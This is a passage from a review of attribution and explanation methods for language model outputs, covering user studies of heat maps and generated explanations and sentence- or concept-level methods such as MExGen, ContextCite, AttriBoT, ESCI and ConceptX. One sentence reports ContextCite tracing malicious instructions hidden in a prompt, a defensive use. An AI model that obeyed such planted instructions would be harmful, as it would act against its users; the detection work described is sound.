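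A longer prompt, with 33 words, got a lower average rating of 3.5, and one participant complained that the number of tokens could make results for long prompts hard to interpret. This was only one prompt, and its programming topic may have made it harder to judge. Still, if 33 words are already a problem, a map of several thousand words probably needs a different display.

### Adding a written explanation

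In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a written explanation makes such graphics easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven graphics from different explanation methods, once alone and once with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. In half the design, the graphics with texts came first. After each graphic, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

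The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust by 0.26 points. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their perceived understanding rose by a similar amount, 0.38 points.

Only one of the seven graphics was a heat map over words. It showed a short biography from which a model had predicted the person's job. The written explanation raised perceived understanding of this graphic by 0.19 points, the smallest gain of the seven, and the 0.14-point gain in trust could be due to chance. People already felt they understood this graphic better than the others, so there was less room for improvement. The differences between the seven gains could also be due to chance, so they don't show that written explanations help less with heat maps, but 0.35 is probably too high an estimate for heat maps.

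The texts also included information that did not explain the pictures. For example, the text beside a heat map of a circuit board included the statement that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That statement could well increase readers' trust without helping them understand the map.

A bigger problem is that people were agreeing with the statement "I understand how the model works", but a heat map of one biography only shows which words influenced one prediction. Someone who strongly agrees after seeing it has probably overestimated their understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a text may improve understanding or merely create an illusion of it, but they asked no questions that could distinguish the two.

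Eidt and Feldhus (2026) did ask such questions in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. They had 18 computer science students use a web tool that shows a token heat map and two other analyses of a language model, each with a generated text. The students rated the heat map lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. But they got almost all the multiple-choice questions right, averaging 95% for novices, 98% for intermediate users and 100% for experts. A third of the questions were about the heat map page, so the novices must have averaged at least 85% on those, even if they made all their mistakes there.

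These students apparently understood more than their ratings suggest, although the questions may have been easy. Everyone saw the generated texts, so the scores don't show whether the texts helped.

Generated texts can also be wrong. The ELIA tool splits each text into claims and checks them against the scores. For the heat maps, 23 of 204 claims (about 11%) failed. The language model that wrote the texts also did part of the checking, so the true error rate may differ. A reader who relies on the text gets these errors in addition to any errors in the map.

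### Feeling informed and judging correctly

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) suggests that perceived understanding doesn't reliably go along with better decisions, so measuring it can't replace the harder tests. The researchers gave 125 people with a high school education difficult problems in maths, physics and chemistry, together with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to depend on whatever came with the answer.

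One group of participants saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. No group saw highlighted words, so the results don't apply directly to heat maps. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

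| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Helped understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | |
| Reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

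People felt they learned most about how the AI had reached its answer from the one-sided argument, but a different model had written that argument from DeepSeek R1's finished answer. The text R1 wrote while working towards its answer got the lowest rating. That text may not reflect what happened inside the model, but it is at least part of the process that produced the answer.

How helpful people found an explanation was also a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. In the group that saw the reasoning, people judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the reasoning helpful and 66.7% when they didn't. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers were right. The group that saw both sides showed the opposite pattern. They judged 64.0% of the answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they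 didn't.

Palod and colleagues' main claim, that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, is harder to accept. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their own results, it was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the others. They mention this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. People who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which is an improvement. Only those who saw the one-sided argument accepted more of the wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points, and with roughly 100 wrong answers per group, that difference could easily be chance.

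Heat maps can improve decisions when readers can check what the maps highlight. Truss and colleagues' figures on circuit boards come from an experiment in which factory inspectors used heat maps of photographs. An inspector can look at a highlighted connector and see whether a part is missing. The text equivalent is a highlight that leads from an invented fact in a summary to the passage in the source document that the model misread. A highlighted word in a physics problem gives readers nothing to check unless they know how the solution should use it.

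### A study of long responses

None of the studies in this section asked people to use highlighted words to judge a response of several thousand tokens. Tan and colleagues' maps for GAIA2 covered inputs of 12,374 tokens on average, but each map explained a single token, and the readers already knew where the error was.

A suitable experiment could use responses of about 5,000 tokens from an open-weight model. Half would have a wrong final answer and an error that experts have located. As in Palod and colleagues' study, participants should know enough to follow the response but not enough to solve the problem. One group would see the response alone, and a second would also see a map that had passed a deletion test. A third would see the same map with its scores shuffled among words of similar length, and a fourth would see whole sentences coloured instead of words.

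The group shown shuffled scores is the most important addition. Colour may help people only by making them read more carefully, in which case the shuffled map would help as much as the real one. Shuffling among words of similar length matters because readers may think longer words are more important, whatever their scores.

One overall map would not help participants much in finding a mistake in the middle of a long response, so they should be able to click on any sentence and see what influenced it. The students in Kou and colleagues' study asked for something similar. With a gradient method, each click takes one backward pass, so the wait would be short.

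Participants would then do three things:

- decide whether the final answer is correct
- mark the first wrong step
- predict whether the model's answer would change if a particular condition were missing from the prompt, which the researchers can check by running the model.

The analysis should report results for right and wrong answers separately, because a map that only makes people more trusting would improve their judgement of right answers and worsen their judgement of wrong ones. Participants should also rate their own understanding, so that researchers can compare those ratings with what participants got right.

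Such a study would need to be larger than the existing ones. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct judgements from 55% to 65% requires about 375 judgements per group, and somewhat more because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Palod and colleagues had 200 per group. If each judgement involves reading 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes, four groups would need about 375 hours of reading, about twice the time that Kou and colleagues' programmers spent marking words.

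## Scoring phrases, concepts and sentences instead of words

Scoring larger units could help with both complaints about word-level maps. Removing 50 sentences takes fewer passes than removing 1,000 tokens, and a coloured sentence is easier to interpret than a coloured comma. The reduction in passes is easy to calculate, but there is much less evidence that larger units bring a map closer to human reasoning.

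### How much sentence units save

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains 50 sentences of about 20 tokens each. Occluding each sentence in turn takes 51 forward passes, including one for the complete prompt, while occluding each token in turn takes 1,001. Occluding each token in the two highest-scoring sentences then adds about 40 passes to the 51, for a total of about 91, or one eleventh of 1,001.

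The saving matters most to an analyst who sees only the model's text and has to generate a new response each time. At the speed and price assumed earlier, 91 responses of 5,000 tokens each take about two and a half hours and cost less than 5 dollars, compared with 28 hours and 50 dollars.

Scoring larger units instead of words saves no computation for gradient methods, because one backward pass already gives a gradient for every token. The analyst can add up the scores within each sentence to make the map easier to read.

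Starting with large units can also hide important words. If two sentences state the same fact, occlusion gives both low scores, as it does for redundant words, so the analyst never examines their words. A sentence also gets a low score if one word raises the target score and another lowers it by the same amount.

### MExGen's search from sentences to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* turns this search into a general procedure called MExGen. It starts with a "scalarizer", a function that turns the model's output into a number. If log-probabilities are available, this number is the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. Otherwise, it is the similarity between the original response and the response to each altered prompt, which the paper measures in several ways:

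- Embedding similarity turns each response into one list of numbers and compares the lists.
- BERTScore matches the tokens of the two responses by how similar they are in context.
- BARTScore measures how likely a second model is to write the original response when given the new one.
- An entailment score measures how far each response follows logically from the other.

MExGen splits the prompt into sentences, scores them, and then breaks up the most important ones. In the paper's tests on summaries, it split up to three high-scoring sentences into phrases of at most ten words. For questions about a short passage, it split only the top sentence, into single words. The other sentences stay whole, so the final explanation mixes whole sentences with phrases or words.

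The procedure works with several scoring methods. The simplest occludes one unit at a time. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, uses ten altered prompts per unit and changes at most three units at once. L-SHAP, which is related to Shapley sampling but needs less computation, changes a unit only together with its close neighbours.

Scoring larger units can take fewer altered prompts, but the choice of scoring method can cancel that reduction. For the 50-sentence prompt, C-LIME needs 500 altered prompts to score the sentences and another 880 to score the mixture of 48 sentences and 40 words. The total of 1,380 is more than plain occlusion of all 1,000 tokens would need, though still far fewer than the 10,000 needed to run C-LIME on every token.

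The automated evaluation deleted up to 20% of each text and measured how far the output changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. XSUM and CNN/DM consist of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD of questions about short passages. PartitionSHAP is an existing method that groups tokens automatically.

| Task and model | PartitionSHAP | Occlusion | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
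|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME had or tied for the best score in four of the five rows. Plain occlusion came close on DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large with a tenth as many altered prompts. Occlusion did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2, the only model that returned just text, perhaps because the effect of one missing unit is harder to detect from text alone.

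These results don't isolate the effect of unit size, because MExGen and PartitionSHAP also compute their scores differently. In the paper's one comparison with identical units, C-LIME did better than Captum's version of LIME, so at least part of MExGen's advantage comes from the scoring method. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters.

### Getting sentence scores from even fewer passes

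If only a few sentences matter, an analyst doesn't need a separate pass for each one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence about half the time, and record the probability $p$ of the response. They then fit a linear formula to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is that sentence's attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most end up at exactly zero. ContextCite can therefore estimate more weights than it has measurements. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it scored 98 sentences with 32 altered prompts, whereas occlusion would have taken 99 passes. It found two sentences that mattered.

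In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 altered prompts matched or beat occlusion, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. No method can beat occlusion when the test removes only the top sentence, because occlusion directly measures the effect of removing each sentence. ContextCite's advantage over occlusion must come from the tests that removed several sentences at once, where redundant evidence matters more.

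The shortcut should work less well when many sentences each contribute a little, as they probably do for a response of 5,000 tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one statement at a time, and usually only a few sentences matter for each statement. An analyst can reuse the same passes for every statement, as with occlusion.

Sentence scores also separate the sentences that cause a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence in the source document, the resulting claim may have no support there, but ContextCite can still find the sentence that caused it. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it finds causes, because the researchers knew what had caused the response.

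*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) still removes sentences one at a time but needs less computation for each removal. Removing a sentence doesn't change the model's intermediate results for the text before it, so the software can reuse them. This halves the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

AttriBoT's other shortcuts are approximations. It can first score whole paragraphs by removing each one, discard those with low scores, and then score the remaining sentences the same way. On HotpotQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing each of its sentences. AttriBoT can also have a smaller model from the same family rescore the large model's response. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model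 had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts sped up the calculation more than 300-fold, making it 30 times as fast as generating the response. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT can be as accurate as ContextCite with far less computation, but they measure accuracy by agreement with the large model's occlusion scores. This measure favours AttriBoT because AttriBoT approximates those scores, whereas ContextCite estimates a sentence's effect when other sentences are missing too.

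The small model needs only the text of the large model's response. An analyst could therefore use this shortcut on a model that returns only text, if its developer has published a smaller model from the same family. But the scores describe the small model, so they may not show when only the large model misreads a sentence.

### A surrogate trained on the model's responses

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026) presents ESCI, a method that uses no altered prompts after training. ESCI collects prompts and responses from the model under study and trains a network to tell real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. It then trains a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen response sentence.

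Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the model, and explaining a new prompt then takes none. The paper compares this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts. But the test prompts had only about 15 sentences each, and occlusion could score each prompt with 16 queries, so ESCI uses fewer queries than occlusion only for more than 1,250 prompts. The analyst also has to train ESCI separately for each model, and the versions tested so far work only for the task they were trained on.

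To test faithfulness, the paper had a model write biographies from prompts made of separate facts about a person. It then kept only the prompt sentences that a method had selected and measured how well the new biography preserved a chosen sentence of the original biography. It repeated the measurement with the selected sentences removed instead. The table shows the difference between the two results for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better.

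| Method | Entailment | Text similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI beat random selection on every measure but never beat LIME. String matching, which looks for shared wording without running the model, beat ESCI on two of the three measures, probably because the biographies copied so much from the facts that finding similar text was nearly enough. The test also has a loophole, because a method that selected every sentence would get an almost perfect score.

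The paper compares ESCI's choices with those of other language models and with string matching, but no people judged their plausibility. In one example, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, ESCI gave 82% of the credit to the request for a simple explanation, while GPT-4o gave it none and put 70% on the question. Removing each sentence of the user's message and generating new answers would show which was closer to the truth. ESCI can't show this because it learns which sentences usually go together and doesn't test what influenced this particular answer.

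### ConceptX and the words that carry meaning

Another approach scores single words, but only those with substantial meaning, which Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) call "concepts" in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. Their method, ConceptX, selects content words such as nouns and verbs and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large network of everyday knowledge. It favours words with many links in ConceptNet but usually keeps every word it finds there.

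ConceptX then takes random sets of concepts and can delete them, replace them with antonyms, or replace them with neutral words that GPT-4o mini suggests to fit the sentence. For "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team", the neutral version replaces "leader" with "individual" and "team" with "group". The model responds to each altered prompt, and an embedding model measures how similar the new response is to the original response. A concept's score is the average similarity when the concept is present minus the average when it is missing.

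Replacing words keeps the sentence grammatical, but the replacements aren't always neutral. The paper's examples replace "dumb" with "silly" and "happening" with "occurring". Such near-synonyms, like "dark" for "black", can give an important word a low score.

Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, a form of Shapley sampling that scores every token, on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. To test faithfulness, they kept only the highest-scoring words of short instructions, replaced the rest with dots, and compared the model's new response with its original one. The two methods did about equally well when up to half of the words remained, and ConceptX was clearly better only when more than half remained.

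An explanation that needs more than half of the prompt is a poor summary. ConceptX's advantage may also come from which words it scores rather than from the scores themselves. Amara and colleagues suggest that by the halfway point ConceptX has restored all the content words, while TokenSHAP still lacks some. Any ranking that put content words first would have the same advantage. Ranking only the content words at random would have tested this, but their random baseline ranks all the words.

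Amara and colleagues tested "human alignment" with 240 instructions such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." They treated "woman" or "man" as the correct explanation and checked where each method ranked it. ConceptX ranked it first or second in more than half of the cases on all three models, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%.

This comparison favours ConceptX because it ranks fewer words. The CEO prompt has eight words but only four content words, so a random ranking of the content words would put "woman" in the top two 50% of the time, compared with 25% for a random ranking of all eight words. TokenSHAP did worse than 25%, so the comparison reveals a weakness in TokenSHAP, but ConceptX's result may be close to chance.

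The test also assumes that the model's answer depended on gender. Gender words got lower scores with GPT-4o mini, which Amara and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is less biased. If they are right, a low rank for "woman" can be correct, even though it counts as a failure in the test.

### Whether people prefer larger units

The most direct evidence comes from MExGen's user study, in which 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company compared maps of news articles and their summaries. Given a choice between a map with only sentences and one that also contained phrases, 56.2% preferred the mixed map and 43.8% the sentence-only map, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The mixed maps also consisted mostly of whole sentences. Nobody saw a map in which every word had its own colour, so the study can't show whether people prefer sentences to words.

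The participants' other choices agreed only partly with the automated tests. They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but their ratings of PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly from those of either method. They also judged maps based on BERTScore more faithful than maps based on log-probabilities, by 54.5% to 35.2% with C-LIME and 60.2% to 34.1% with L-SHAP. In the automated tests, log-probability maps were the most robust to changes in the measure of success. The paper suggests that having only the model's text may be no disadvantage, but the participants judged the maps by eye, so their answers are evidence of plausibility.

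Sentence scores can match human judgments of evidence quite well. Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT's scores with the supporting sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked. Making the calculation 300 times as fast reduced average precision by only 10%. The fast scores agreed better with the annotators than with the large model's own scores. A small model can apparently find the evidence that people marked whether or not the large model relied on it, so agreement with people is weak evidence that the scores explain the large model.

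Larger units also make agreement easier. If one annotator marks "wonderful" and another marks "actor" in the same sentence, they agree completely when scored by sentence, even though they chose different words. A map that highlights "the" in that sentence would also match both annotators at the sentence level. Sun and colleagues' results for span pairs suggest that some larger units fit human reasons better, but a higher score for sentences may only mean that sentences are easier to match.

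### What larger units hide

Suppose a source document contains the sentence "The board did not approve the merger", and a model summarises it as "The board approved the merger." Removing the sentence makes "approved" much less likely, so the sentence gets a high score. From this score, the analyst can see where the claim came from, but not why it is wrong.

To find out whether the model used "not", the analyst has to remove only that word from the source and rescore the summary. If "approved" becomes more likely, "not" did affect the output, but something else outweighed it. If nothing changes, the word had no effect. Numbers and names need the same test. If the summary gives a dose of 20 mg where the source has 200 mg, a high score for the whole sentence doesn't show that the model misread the number.

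Splitting the sentence into words solves this problem for MExGen but not for ConceptX, which never scores the word "not". Amara and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptX's filter can miss function words that express negation. The filter would probably also drop the number from one of their test prompts, "Explain the process of mitosis in 200 words", because numbers aren't among the parts of speech they list.

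Similarity scores can miss a changed fact even when the units are small. If two responses differ only in "20 mg" and "200 mg", an embedding model will probably rate them as almost identical because so little of the wording changes. In a response of 250 sentences, the changed sentence is also only a small part of the text. An entailment score is better suited to detecting contradictions. If log-probabilities are available, explaining the log-probability of the number itself avoids the problem.

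The analyst's choice of boundaries also affects the scores. A 40-word sentence often scores higher than a 10-word one simply because removing it takes away more of the prompt. MExGen's automated tests allow for this by dividing each unit's score by its number of tokens. Long sentences also mix relevant and irrelevant facts, so CAGE's sentence graph can pass credit to the wrong part of the prompt. Captum lets users group words themselves, which keeps names such as "Palm Coast" together, but two users may then get different maps of the same response. An analyst should report the boundaries along with the scores.

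### Choosing a unit for the purpose

The best unit depends on what the reader needs to find out. The last row of the table is the least certain, because no study has tested such maps on lay readers for responses of several thousand tokens.

| Purpose | Unit | Way to score it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging one wrong token | Single tokens, including function words | Explain the difference in log-probability between the wrong token and the right one, then mask the top tokens | Names and numbers that span several tokens |
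| Locating the source of a claim | Sentences, then the words of the top one or two | Use occlusion or ContextCite with the claim's log-probability as the target | Repeated facts, and sentences that caused the claim without supporting it |
| Explaining a long response to a lay reader | Sentences or short paragraphs | Score the prompt and the earlier response for whichever sentence the reader selects | A missed "not" or number, and readers who take a plausible map as proof that the answer is right |
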